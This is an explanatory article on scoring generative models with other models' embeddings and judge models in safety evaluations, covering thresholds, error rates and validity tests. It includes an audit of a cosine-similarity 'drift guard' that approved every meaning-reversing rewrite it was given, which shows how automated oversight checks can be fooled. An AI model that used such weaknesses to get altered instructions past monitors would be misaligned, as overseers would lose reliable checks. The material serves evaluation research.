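# Using one model's embeddings to judge another model's outputs in safety evaluations

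## What it means to score one model's outputs with another

Developers and auditors of generative AI often use one model to assess another. For example, to check whether an image generator draws recognisable pictures of real people, they can run a hundred thousand images, too many to inspect by eye, through a face recogniser and count the matches. Others have a language model label a chatbot's answers as harmful or safe. The model under test is the *generator*, and the model that assesses its outputs is the *scorer*. The result is usually reported as a claim about safety, such as "the generator imitates a real person in 2% of images". The reliability of that claim depends on the scorer and on every step used to turn its scores into the claim.

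### Embeddings and judge models

Many scorers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers by which a model represents an image, a recording or a text. ArcFace, a widely used face recogniser, turns a photograph of a face into 512 numbers. Its training pulls the lists for one person's photographs towards the same direction and pushes the lists for different people apart. Comparing two whole lists therefore indicates whether the photographs show the same person, though no single number stands for the nose or the eyes.

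The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. *AnyPhoto* (2026), which presents a method for generating group photographs of particular people, applies it to faces in the standard form:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two embeddings, and the denominator is the product of their vector lengths. For example, if a reference photograph has the two-number embedding (3, 4) and a generated image has (4, 3), the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A second generated image, with the embedding (−4, 3), is at a right angle to the reference, and its similarity is 0 because the products add up to −12 + 12 = 0. The similarity depends only on the directions of the embeddings, so doubling every number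 in one of them doesn't change it. It ranges from −1 to 1.

*Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia, 2026), a paper from the company Phota Labs, reports a mean cosine similarity of 0.64 between the faces that OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 generated and the people it was supposed to depict. Whether 0.64 is high depends on the scores the face recogniser gives for two real photographs of the same person and for photographs of two strangers. The score does not mean there is a 64% chance that the face is the right one.

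A judge model is a scorer that returns a verdict or a grade. It is usually a language model that receives the output and written criteria. Ren and colleagues used both kinds of scorer. ArcFace measured identity, while two vision-language judges (language models that also take images) graded from 0 to 10 how well each image followed its instruction and how good it looked. Companies also run judges in live products. OpenAI's *introducing gpt oss safeguard* describes an internal model, Safety Reasoner, that applies written policies to the outputs of its image and video generators and blocks unsafe ones in real time. Because the criteria are plain text, an evaluator can change them without retraining anything, though the verdicts still need checking against human labels.

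### Identity, concepts and text

Checking identity is the use closest to what recognition models were built for. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked whether image generators have memorised real people's faces or invent a plausible face when a prompt contains a name. They took 1,269 public figures from Wikipedia, from the very famous to the obscure, and had four generators draw each person four times. They measured memorisation by the average cosine similarity, in ArcFace embeddings, between those four images and a real photograph. The similarity rose with the person's fame, as a measure of memorisation should, but only moderately (correlations of 0.36 to 0.53, depending on the generator), and the researchers call it a noisy proxy for true memorisation. Audits of voice cloning work the same way. *RVCBench* (2026) feeds each cloned recording and a real one to a speaker-verification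 model, which returns a similarity score and a decision to accept or reject the match.

Concept presence comes up when developers try to remove something from an image generator, such as nudity or guns. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, define success with an indicator $\phi_c$ that equals 1 if and only if an image shows the concept $c$. The *concept risk* of a generator $M$ on prompts $p$ from a distribution $\mathcal{P}$ is then

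$$\mathrm{Risk}(M,\mathcal{P}) = \Pr\big(\phi_c(M(p)) = 1\big),$$

the probability that a prompt produces an image with the concept in it. On paper $\phi_c$ is never wrong. In an experiment some trained model has to stand in for it. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses CLIP for objects, a model that places images and phrases in one embedding space, so that an evaluator can compare a picture directly with the words "a gun".

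Embeddings can show whether two text answers are about the same thing, for instance when a tester rephrases a question to see if the reply changes. Whether an answer is harmful depends on a policy, and a judge model is the natural tool for assessing that. eWeek, reporting on OpenAI's public Safety Evaluations Hub, described an "autograder" that assesses how models respond to requests for hate speech or help with illegal activities. The main figure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies.

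### From an output to a safety claim

All of these evaluations run through the same chain. The generator produces an output, the scorer turns it into a score, a threshold turns the score into a decision, the decisions add up to a rate, and somebody offers the rate as evidence for a claim. (A judge that answers "harmful" or "safe" merges the score and the decision.)

*FaceKit* (2026), a toolkit for studying faces in rare diseases, trained a generator on patients' photographs and tested whether its synthetic faces reveal who the patients are. It sampled 4,785 synthetic faces and measured each one's distance from the training photographs, with a smaller distance meaning a closer match. It set the threshold using 957 real photographs of 661 patients who were held out of the generator's training. The synthetic faces passed if they matched training photographs no more often than the held-out photographs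 did.

A scorer cannot always score an output. In *FaceKit*, 39 of the synthetic images contained no detectable face, which is too few to matter. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026), which audits two face generators with two recognisers, drops every image for which a recogniser gives no usable embedding. The recognisers can fail on different images, so their results may be based on slightly different data. The dropped images are also unlikely to be a random sample. A badly distorted face is hard to detect and would probably have scored low, so leaving it out raises the average similarity.

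A score may not measure what the evaluator intends it to measure. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played people pairs of recordings, some real and some cloned. When listeners heard a clone alongside a real recording of the speaker it imitated, they judged the two to be different people in 41% of their responses. A model's accuracy on speaker labels also did not determine how well it agreed with listeners, since one model with a 12% error rate agreed with them as well as models with error rates below 2%. *MUTE* (2026), which tests a method for protecting voice recordings against misuse, reports speaker-verification scores but notes that they do not directly measure how similar the voices sound to people.

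Turning a score into a decision requires a threshold and a definition of what counts, and researchers using the same scorer sometimes choose different ones. NudeNet, a standard scorer for nudity removal, detects exposed body parts in images and gives each detection a confidence score. *Beyond Text Prompts* sets the confidence threshold at 0.6, *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) at 0.45, and *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) at 0.7. The lists of body parts also differ. *Beyond Text Prompts* includes exposed feet, armpits and bellies, so a picture of someone barefoot on a beach can count as nudity there but as harmless in the evaluation that uses 0.7. Differences between the three papers' nudity rates therefore reflect their definitions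 of nudity as much as the methods they test.

A success rate depends on whether refused attempts are counted. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) reports 56 attempts to obtain a picture of Wonder Woman. The generators refused 15 times and produced the character 40 times, which is 71% of all attempts or 98% of those that weren't refused. For the actor Daniel Craig, there were 7 refusals and 19 likenesses, which gives 34% or 39%. Both rates are defensible. The first measures how often a user gets the picture, and the second measures how often the generators can draw the subject when they don't refuse.

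The last step is turning the rate into a claim, and loose wording can overstate the result. *FaceKit* concludes that a face from its generator is no more likely to match a training patient than another real photograph of the same syndrome is, and it limits this conclusion to what its three recognisers can resolve. Saying that "the generator does not reproduce patients" would greatly overstate this, because at a reference rate of 1%, for example, 47 of the 4,746 detectable synthetic faces could match and the generator would still pass. OpenAI similarly built its safe completion tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. It also warns against comparing them with scores from earlier system cards, because policies, graders and datasets have changed since.

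### How biometric testing describes a recogniser

Laboratories that test fingerprint, face and voice recognition have long measured a scorer's errors on pairs of samples whose origin they know. A *mated* pair comes from one person and a *non-mated* pair from two different people. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of non-mated pairs that score at or above the threshold, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of mated pairs that score below it. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) defines both as expectations for a person drawn at random from the target population. A recogniser's FMR therefore depends on the people on whom it is measured.

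Here are invented scores for twenty pairs of photographs.

| Kind of pair | Cosine similarities, highest first |
|---|---|
| Ten mated pairs | 0.91, 0.84, 0.78, 0.72, 0.66, 0.61, 0.55, 0.47, 0.38, 0.29 |
| Ten non-mated pairs | 0.52, 0.41, 0.33, 0.27, 0.22, 0.18, 0.12, 0.07, 0.03, −0.04 |

Counting at three thresholds gives:

| Threshold | Non-mated pairs at or above it | FMR | Mated pairs below it | FNMR |
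|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 0.45 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 0.60 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 4 of 10 | 40% |

Raising the threshold removes false matches and adds false non-matches. No threshold eliminates both, because the highest non-mated score (0.52) is above the lowest mated score (0.29). Testers plot the two error rates against each other over all thresholds as a detection error trade-off (DET) curve, which describes the recogniser without requiring a choice of threshold.

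An audit that reports a single match rate for a generator has to choose a threshold, and the choice affects the result. Suppose a generated face scores 0.50 against a real person's photograph. The generator counts as having imitated that person at a threshold of 0.45 but not at 0.60. A strict threshold favors a developer who wants to show that a generator doesn't imitate real people, while a lenient one favors a company that sells faithful likenesses. Ren and colleagues avoid the choice by reporting the match rate over a range of thresholds. The methods they compare differ little at lenient thresholds and most clearly above 0.6.

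The FMR also applies to a single comparison, and audits often make many. If an auditor compares one synthetic face with photographs of 1,000 people at an FMR of 0.1%, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The same measures apply to concept detectors and judge models under different names. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the scorer flags, and corresponds to 1 − FNMR. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, and corresponds to 1 − FMR.

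### What the biometric standard covers

The models that score faces and voices are often the same ones used for biometric recognition. *RVCBench* and *MUTE* both use SpeechBrain's ECAPA-TDNN, a publicly available speaker-verification model, and Alper et al. and Ren et al. both use ArcFace, a face-recognition model. *HeyGen Voice* (2026), which presents a voice-cloning system, describes speaker similarity measured with a verification model as a common way to evaluate this kind of speech generator.

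*Biometric performance testing and reporting* (ISO/IEC 19795-1:2021) sets rules for testing such recognisers. It specifies error rates, test protocols, and requirements for keeping records and reporting results. It also covers the choice of test subjects, the size of a test, samples that the system fails to acquire, and the uncertainty of the estimates. Testers need only the comparison scores and decisions, not knowledge of the algorithm, so the standard suits an evaluator who has downloaded someone else's recogniser. It is now due for revision.

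The ISO/IEC standard does not cover measuring error rates for people who deliberately try to subvert the system, for example by presenting a fake to the sensor, which is where safety evaluators need help. Mansfield and Wayman set a similar limit in 2002. Their basic impostor is a stranger who makes a "zero-effort" attempt, submitting his or her own face or voice and happening to match. A cloned voice is made to resemble one particular speaker, so an FMR of 0.1% among strangers does not indicate how often the recogniser will accept clones.

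The labels are also a problem, because a mated pair consists of two samples from one person, and a generated sample doesn't come from a person. Mansfield and Wayman excluded artificial images from their tests, partly because such images would probably bias the results for recognisers that model faces the way the image-making software does. An evaluator of generators can't exclude them, because the test is about those images.

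## Stating the safety claim and checking what the score measures

### A claim that could be false

An evaluation should begin with a claim that its results could refute. "The generator does not imitate real people" is too vague because it doesn't specify which people, what counts as imitation, who decides, or how many cases would be too many. A testable version is "when a prompt names nobody, fewer than 1 in 1,000 generated faces look so much like a person in the training data that a friend would recognise that person". This version specifies which prompts to run, which photographs to compare against, whose judgement counts, and what result would refute it.

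Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, describe the same work in social-science terms. They distinguish the *background concept* (imitation in the everyday sense), the *systematized concept* (an explicit definition of it), the *measurement instrument* (here a recogniser with its threshold and reference photographs) and the individual measurements. They argue that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. The instrument then becomes the definition by default, so "imitation" means any face that ArcFace scores above 0.6.

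The definition determines which scorer is suitable. If the worry is that generated faces will pass an automated identity check, a face recogniser measures this almost directly. It is only a proxy for human perception if the worry is that friends will be fooled, and the evaluator then needs evidence that it is a good one. It also matters whose perception that is. Ren and colleagues argue that a stranger can compare a face with a reference photograph but may miss the subtle features that make it look like a particular person. In their preference study, which had ten subjects, only the subjects themselves or people who knew them personally judged the images.

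### Which error flatters the claim

A scorer can err in two directions, and usually only one makes the claim look better than it is. Missed matches do this for the claim "the generator does not imitate real people", because each likeness the recogniser misses lowers the reported rate of imitation. The claim "the edit keeps the person's identity" looks better than it is when the recogniser makes false matches, accepting a face that has turned into somebody else's.

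| Claim | Flattering error | Property of the scorer to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The generator does not imitate real people | Missing a real likeness | FNMR |
| The edit keeps the person's identity | Matching a face that is now someone else's | FMR |
| The generator no longer draws guns | Missing a gun | Sensitivity to guns |
| The chatbot's answers are safe | Labelling a harmful answer safe | Sensitivity to harmful answers |
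| The rewritten instruction means the same | Approving a changed meaning | Share of changed instructions approved |

In the earlier twenty-pair example, the recogniser had an FMR of 0% and an FNMR of 40% at a threshold of 0.60. At 0.30, its FMR was 30% and its FNMR was 10%. Suppose 100 of 1,000 generated faces imitate someone. At 0.60 the recogniser finds 60 of them, so the developer reports 6% instead of 10%. Now suppose 100 of 1,000 edits turn the person into someone else. The recogniser rejects all 100 at 0.60, but at 0.30 it accepts 30 of them as the original person. So it makes little sense to copy a threshold from a paper that makes the opposite kind of claim.

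Biometric testers have the same problem with their terms. Biometric Update, a trade news site, points out that the meaning of "false acceptance" depends on what the person claims. If someone truthfully claims never to have registered in a database, a false match makes the system reject them.

False matches do less damage than missed likenesses because they can only raise the measured imitation rate. If a recogniser that misses few likenesses finds only 3 matches in 10,000 images, the evaluator can conclude that the imitation rate is low without knowing how many of the 3 are real.

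A model can also satisfy some claims trivially. Ren and colleagues note that an editing model that returns the photograph unchanged preserves identity perfectly, so they grade separately whether the model made the requested change. Similarly, a generator could satisfy a "no imitation" claim by drawing faces too blurred to match anybody.

### Convergent and discriminant tests

Knowing which error to look for helps little if the score measures the wrong property. A score has construct validity to the degree that it measures what the evaluator uses it to measure. A *convergent* test checks whether the score agrees with an independent measure of the same property, such as people's ratings. A *discriminant* test checks whether the score stays the same when only an irrelevant feature changes, such as the lighting in a photograph or the length of a recording.

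*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) uses embedding distance to track what groups of language models talk about, and it includes a good convergent test of that measure. The researchers sorted pairs of discussion excerpts into five equal groups by distance and drew 40 pairs from each. Evaluators then rated how similar the excerpts were in meaning, without knowing a pair's group or which model had written it. Distance was strongly associated with the ratings. Sampling from all five groups was sensible, because otherwise most pairs might have come from the middle of the range. But texts that differ a lot in meaning usually differ in vocabulary too, so a score that only counted shared words might also have done well.

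Convergent tests on faces have the same weakness. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) compared six neural networks with the same architecture but trained on different tasks. Across three experiments, 864 people arranged pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked. On randomly chosen synthetic faces seen from the front, all six networks predicted the human judgements about equally well. On pairs built to make the networks disagree as much as possible, two networks predicted the judgements clearly less well than the other four. An evaluator who had run only an ordinary convergent test would have had no reason to avoid those two.

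ArcFace does poorly on a more demanding test of this kind. In *AlignFace*, Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026) changed between 3 and 15 features of a face at a time, such as nose shape, jaw width or hair length. They made two edited versions of each original and asked 78 people which one looked more like it. ArcFace and two other recognisers, FaceNet and CosFace, agreed with people significantly less often than a metric the researchers had trained on such judgements. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the recognisers, which are trained to ignore changes in hair or lip colour, but those changes matter for a claim about how a face looks to people. Huang and colleagues warn that a recogniser can understate a privacy risk by classifying two faces as different when people still see them as similar. The same error would make a claim of no imitation look better supported than it is.

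Agreement with people isn't sufficient either, because people and the scorer may be reacting to the same irrelevant feature. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a toxicity classifier that could agree with human labels simply because both treat African American English as toxic. The title refers to the habit of treating a distance between embeddings as a direct measure of some concept.

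They explain what goes wrong by imagining an ideal encoder (a model that produces embeddings) that neatly splits each text's embedding into a part $c$ for the property of interest and a part $z$ for everything else, such as topic, style and author. The cosine similarity of texts $i$ and $j$ is then

$$\cos(e_i,e_j)=\frac{c_i\cdot c_j+z_i\cdot z_j}{\sqrt{\lVert c_i\rVert^2+\lVert z_i\rVert^2}\;\sqrt{\lVert c_j\rVert^2+\lVert z_j\rVert^2}}.$$

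If $z$ is much longer than $c$, it dominates the score. If $c$ has length 1 and $z$ has length 3, for example, the denominator is 10. Two texts that share a topic and style but take opposite positions score (−1 + 9)/10 = 0.8. Two texts that take the same position but have unrelated topics and styles score (1 + 0)/10 = 0.1. The pair that disagrees scores much higher, even though the encoder has recorded the disagreement perfectly.

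Real encoders don't always separate $c$ from $z$ cleanly. Li and colleagues show that training without labels doesn't guarantee this separation, because a mixture of the two can explain the training data equally well. Their result doesn't directly apply to a face recogniser such as ArcFace, which learns from identity labels. Those labels should make identity a strong influence on its embeddings, but they don't rule out other influences.

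### A protocol for checking validity

Li and colleagues turn these ideas into a *Construct Validity Protocol* with three phases. The evaluator first defines the property, lists the irrelevant features that might affect the score, and collects examples that experts agree are high, low or borderline. The next phase is to design the score so that it depends less on those features, for instance by masking names or by subtracting the score of a rewritten text from which a language model has removed the property. The last phase is a set of "validity cards". Here they are, applied to a recogniser that checks for imitation:

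| Evidence | Question | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Do harmless processing choices change the score? | Crop and resize the same photographs slightly differently |
| Convergent | Does the score agree with an independent measure? | Ask friends of the people shown |
| Discriminant and incremental | Do irrelevant features predict the score, and does it add anything beyond them? | Predict the score from hair and background alone |
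| Known groups | Does the score separate clear cases? | Compare one person's photographs with strangers' |
| Criterion-related | Does the score predict a relevant outcome? | See whether viewers name the person unprompted |

They regard the discriminant and incremental card as the main diagnostic. They tried it on GoEmotions, a dataset of comments that people have labelled by emotion, with an embedding-based score for gratitude. Topic features alone accounted for 78% of the variation in the score, and length and punctuation accounted for 2%. Adding the score to those features slightly improved prediction of the human labels, raising the AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen true case ranks above a randomly chosen non-case) from 0.966 to 0.983.

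The 78% is hard to interpret, although it looks damning. The topic features came from word counts, and the word "thanks" is also the best evidence of gratitude. A feature that forms part of the property shouldn't be listed as irrelevant, and deciding which features those are takes judgement.

Published work rarely includes this kind of check. Li and colleagues reviewed 17 influential language-processing papers that proposed measures of social concepts. Eleven gave full evidence of stability, but a stable score can still measure the wrong thing. One gave full convergent evidence. None fully showed discriminant validity, and six didn't address discriminant validity in any substantive way.

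Anyone with a language model can run a simple version of both tests. *AutoMetrics* (2025), which generates evaluation metrics automatically, has a language model make some outputs worse and only rephrase or reorder others. A valid quality score should fall for the worsened outputs and stay about the same for the rest. For a judge model, the harmless changes would include changes in style, such as tone or length.

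### An audit of cosine thresholds

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, shows what can happen when nobody runs a discriminant test. The paper audits software built around AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. Such software often compares two texts by cosine similarity and acts at a fixed threshold, for example to drop duplicate documents or to check whether a rewritten instruction has kept its meaning. One production system had a "drift guard" for this second purpose, meant to raise an alarm when the similarity between an instruction and its rewrite fell below 0.60.

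Frias gave the guard 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it flagged none of them. One changed an instruction to withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness into an instruction to administer it, and that pair scored 0.9608. All 56 scored above 0.83, well above the threshold of 0.60. The guard also flagged none of the 15 faithful rewrites, so it approved every rewrite it was given. A developer who had tested it only on faithful rewrites would have recorded a perfect result.

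Even with a threshold tuned on the test data, the guard's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) didn't exceed 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. The guard did worst when "must" became "should" or a quantity changed, and there the altered instructions nearly always scored *higher* than the faithful rewrites.

A writer can reverse an instruction by adding or swapping one word, but replaces most of the words when rephrasing it. Frias measured overlap as the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. "Withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" share three of five words, an overlap of 0.6. In the audit's texts, overlap with the original averaged about 0.72 for natural reversals and about 0.06 for full faithful rewrites, so a score that tracks wording will rate the reversal as closer to the original.

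To separate the two influences, Frias built a 2×2 set of pairs in which the decision is the same or opposite and the wording is close or distant. With the invented original "Never share the patient's address with outside firms", the four cells might look like this:

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Same decision** | Don't share the patient's address with outside firms | Keep other companies from learning where this person lives |
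| **Opposite decision** | Always share the patient's address with outside firms | Let other companies know where this person lives |

Both sentences in the left column share seven of nine words with the original, and both in the right column share none. So a difference in score within a column can't come from how many words a sentence shares with the original.

The audit had two tasks with ten originals each, which gives 10 pairs per cell and 80 pairs in all. Frias ran nine encoder configurations on both tasks, so each comparison produced 18 results:

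| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Naive: agreements in distant wording against reversals in close wording | 0.000 in 13 of 18 results, at most 0.040 in the others |
| Matched: same against opposite decision, with similar wording overlap | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| Control: close against distant wording | 0.975 to 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0 means that every reversal scored above every agreement. Anyone who ran only the naive comparison would conclude that embeddings get meaning backwards. In the matched comparison, the encoder from the production guard was at chance (0.535 and 0.440), but others did much better. The two strongest configurations distinguished complete reversals from close paraphrases with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90. Some encoders are therefore sensitive to the difference between "withhold" and "administer", although all nine are far more sensitive to wording.

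The naive comparison misled Frias too. In an early test, reversals moved the embedding less than restatements did in all 180 cases, and Frias treated this as a headline finding for a while. With overlap held constant, reversals moved the embedding more than restatements did in 29 of 36 comparisons.

A capable encoder is not enough for a valid gate. The best threshold for pairs with close wording differed from the best threshold for pairs with distant wording by a median of 0.26, and in deployment the kind of pair is unknown. Frias tried three repairs. Switching to one of the strongest encoders failed outright. A rule that accounted for word overlap reached a balanced accuracy of 0.75 on one set of texts but only 0.53 on a set written in a separate session. A model trained to detect contradiction similarly fell from an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.53. A team that had tested either of the last two repairs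 only on its own examples would have deployed it.

The audit has only 10 pairs per cell, so most cells' confidence intervals include chance. A single annotator supplied the labels. One language model under one operator generated the texts, which are mostly short software and clinical instructions, and Frias audited only one deployed system from end to end. The numbers for particular encoders could easily shift in a larger study. But the gap between the naive and matched comparisons is much too large to be sampling error, and it has an explanation that doesn't depend on the encoder.

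*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports a related result for CLIP-style image-text models. Putting "not" in front of a phrase shifted its embedding by about 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. The embedding therefore does encode negation, and the paper attributes the failure to how plain similarity uses it. The signal was weaker for "no" than for "not a". An evaluator who wants to confirm that a picture contains no gun is probably better off checking for low similarity to "a gun" than comparing the picture with "no gun".

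### What voice, emotion and image embeddings register

Matched tests are easiest to build with text, since anyone can write the four sentences. For voices and faces, researchers have identified several counterparts to shared wording.

In *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) studied what seven speaker-verification models encode by trying to predict measurable features of a voice from its embedding. They could predict average pitch and features related to timbre (the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch), but mostly not speech rate, the length of voiced sounds or variation in pitch. A cloned voice with the right timbre and the wrong rhythm can therefore score well, even though rhythm is part of how people recognise each other. The researchers propose a separate rhythm measure, which compares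 how long a speaker holds different types of sound.

They also tested whether irrelevant features of the recordings affected the results, using the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. When they split one speaker's recordings into two groups at random, the EER was about 50%, as expected for indistinguishable groups. When they separated short recordings from long ones, it fell to between 30% and 39%, which means the models were partly distinguishing the groups by length. Moderate background noise lowered the EER to between 15% and 38%. Noise as loud as the speech lowered it to 10% or less, so the models treated the noisy and clean versions of a recording as different people. A simple filter that changed the tonal balance lowered one model's EER to 1%.

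All of these effects lower the similarity between two recordings of one voice and so cause missed matches. A voice generator could appear not to imitate anyone because its output is noisy or its clips are short. The remedies take little effort. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend generating the same sentences as in the real recordings, measuring the noise level in both sets of audio, and adjusting the generated audio to match the tonal balance of the real audio. In their tests, the tonal adjustment brought the EER back to between 44% and 50%.

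A more accurate speaker recogniser does not seem to be closer to human hearing. Tang and Groh's results with listeners had hinted at this, and Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested it systematically in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*. They trained five kinds of speaker model with seven training objectives each and compared the similarity scores with listeners' ratings of how alike two speakers sound. Over the 35 combinations, the correlation between a model's EER and its agreement with listeners was only +0.07. The training objective had a large effect on that agreement. Two versions of one model had the same EER of 1.47%, but their correlations with listeners were 0.11 and 0.41.

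They left out pairs of recordings from the same speaker, which is worth copying because a score of 1 for the same speaker and 0 for different speakers already correlates at 0.715 with the ratings. With those pairs included, almost any recogniser would appear to match human judgements of similarity. A model can even get better at predicting those judgements while getting worse at recognising speakers. When Chen and colleagues reduced one model's embeddings to three numbers, its correlation with listeners' ratings rose from 0.08 to 0.74, but its EER also rose, from 1.6% to 20.5%. The reduced version would be a better guide than the original to whether a cloned voice sounds like the victim, but useless for checking whether the clone can get past a bank's voice lock.

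Emotion embeddings have a more serious problem. Developers of expressive speech often use them to check whether generated speech carries the same emotion as a reference recording. In *The False Resonance*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the widely used model emotion2vec by comparing a reference with two candidates, only one of which had the same emotion. When all three recordings had the same speaker and words, the matching candidate scored as more similar in 63% of cases on one dataset and 50% on another, where chance is 50%. When only the candidate with the wrong emotion repeated the reference's words, the matching candidate scored higher in just 3.4% and 20% of cases. Results this far below chance mean that the score depends on the words almost regardless of the emotion. Giving the wrong candidate the reference's speaker had a similar but weaker effect.

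Fine-tuned versions of the model were less affected by these distractions, but they matched people's choices between synthetic candidates in only 52% to 65% of cases. Tsai and colleagues also found that randomly chosen recordings had raw similarities between 0.92 and 0.98, so a reported emotion similarity of 0.95 is roughly what two unrelated recordings would get.

*F?D* (Kabra and Balakrishnan, 2024) found comparable effects in a measure of the distance between whole sets of images. The study used 1,427 pairs of synthetic faces that differed in roughly one attribute, and real photographs with parts of the face blurred. Features from models trained on ImageNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects and animals, responded strongly to hats and hardly at all to blurred eyes. Features from a classifier of gender, age and race put a lot of weight on hair length. ArcFace, a face recognition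 model, did register blurring of the eyes, nose and mouth. These results concern distances between sets and don't transfer directly to the similarity of two faces, but they fit the pattern in the voice studies that an embedding emphasises whatever helped with its training task.

### Building a matched-pair test

An evaluator can adapt Frias's design to almost any scorer. Suppose a face recogniser is used to check whether an editing model preserves a person's identity. The score is meant to measure identity, and the most likely confounder is styling (hair, clothes and background), because an edited photograph may keep all of these even if the face changes.

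1. Choose a set of people like those in the planned evaluation, and take one photograph of each as the anchor.
2. Find four partners for each anchor: the same person in the same styling, the same person in new styling, another person in the same styling, and another person in new styling. The third is the hard one to get. Photographing volunteers in the same room with the same clothes and a similar haircut works well.
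3. Let somebody who won't be choosing the scorer or its threshold collect at least some of the pairs, and have a second person check the labels.
4. Score every pair, and compare same-person with other-person pairs within each kind of styling and then across the two.

Here are invented scores for four anchors:

| Anchor | Same person, same styling | Same person, new styling | Other person, same styling | Other person, new styling |
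|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

With the styling held constant, the right person scores higher in all four comparisons in the same styling and all four in new styling, so the recogniser does register identity. The easiest comparison, between the first and last columns of scores, also gives four out of four and by a huge margin, but part of that margin comes from styling. This naive comparison makes the recogniser look better than it is, whereas the one in Frias's audit made the scorers look worse than they were. When the same person in new styling is compared with another person in the same styling, the right person scores higher only twice.

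A threshold of 0.45 wrongly accepts three of the four strangers who share the anchor's styling and wrongly rejects two of the four photographs that show the right person in new styling. Which error matters depends on the claim. If the claim is "the edit keeps the person's identity", the false acceptances matter, because those strangers resemble edits that changed the face and left the rest alone. If the claim is "the generator does not imitate real people", the false rejections matter, because a generator that has memorised someone can put that person in a new setting.

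Four anchors illustrate the arithmetic but are far too few to base a decision on. Even with ten, random scoring would get at least eight comparisons right about 5% of the time.

For a voice recogniser, the hard pairs are one speaker recorded on a phone and in a studio, and two speakers recorded on the same phone, with the same sentences and clip lengths throughout. For a nudity detector, the hard pair is a nude figure in a dim room and a person in a swimsuit on a bright beach. For a judge model, it is a harmful answer in calm clinical language and a harmless answer full of alarming words.

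## Setting a threshold and turning a score into evidence

### Reading a threshold off the non-mated scores

Even if a recogniser passes a matched-pair test, an evaluator can't interpret a similarity of 0.6 without scores for known mated and non-mated pairs.

The usual way to set a threshold is to choose a tolerable FMR, score a large number of non-mated pairs, and find the value that only that share of them exceeds. Razeghi (2026), in *On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification*, writes the rule as

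$$\tau_\alpha = \inf\Big\{t : \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{s_\ell > t\} \le \alpha\Big\},$$

where $s_1,\dots,s_L$ are the non-mated scores and $\alpha$ is the target FMR. The sum counts the scores above $t$, so the threshold is the lowest value that at most a share $\alpha$ of the scores exceed. One of Razeghi's calibration sets has two photographs of each of 250 people, which gives 124,500 non-mated pairs. At a target of 0.1%, 124 of those pairs may exceed the threshold, so the threshold is the 125th-highest score.

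The threshold needed for a given FMR depends on the recogniser. On one set of computer-rendered faces, Razeghi's three recognisers needed thresholds of 0.399, 0.496 and 0.523 for an FMR of 0.1%. A similarity of 0.45 would be a match for the first but not for the other two.

The mated pairs then show how many true matches the threshold rejects. Razeghi counted how many of 200 rendered people were recognisable at these thresholds, meaning that at least 95% of the pairs of images of that person matched. The count was 70 for the recogniser with the lowest threshold, and 9 and 2 for the other two. All three had the same target FMR, so an FMR reported without an FNMR gives little indication of how many likenesses a recogniser will miss.

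The calibration pairs need to go through the same steps as the outputs. Ren and colleagues compare each generated face with an average of the embeddings of several photographs of the person, which reduces the influence of any one pose or expression. A threshold calibrated on pairs of single photographs doesn't apply to that comparison. Calibration should also use different people from those used to report the error rates, as in Razeghi's main test. Even then, the measured FMR is uncertain and can differ between demographic groups.

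### The border-control study

Suitable real photographs are often hard to get, which makes it tempting to borrow a threshold from another dataset. *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (Apila, 2026) examines this for border control. The European Union's new Entry/Exit System compares travellers' faces with stored photographs. Its rules require the central system to have an FNMR below 1% at an FMR of 0.05%, but they don't tell member states how to set the thresholds for their own checks. Legal and privacy limits make it difficult to calibrate on travellers' photographs, so Apila tested whether synthetic faces could be used instead.

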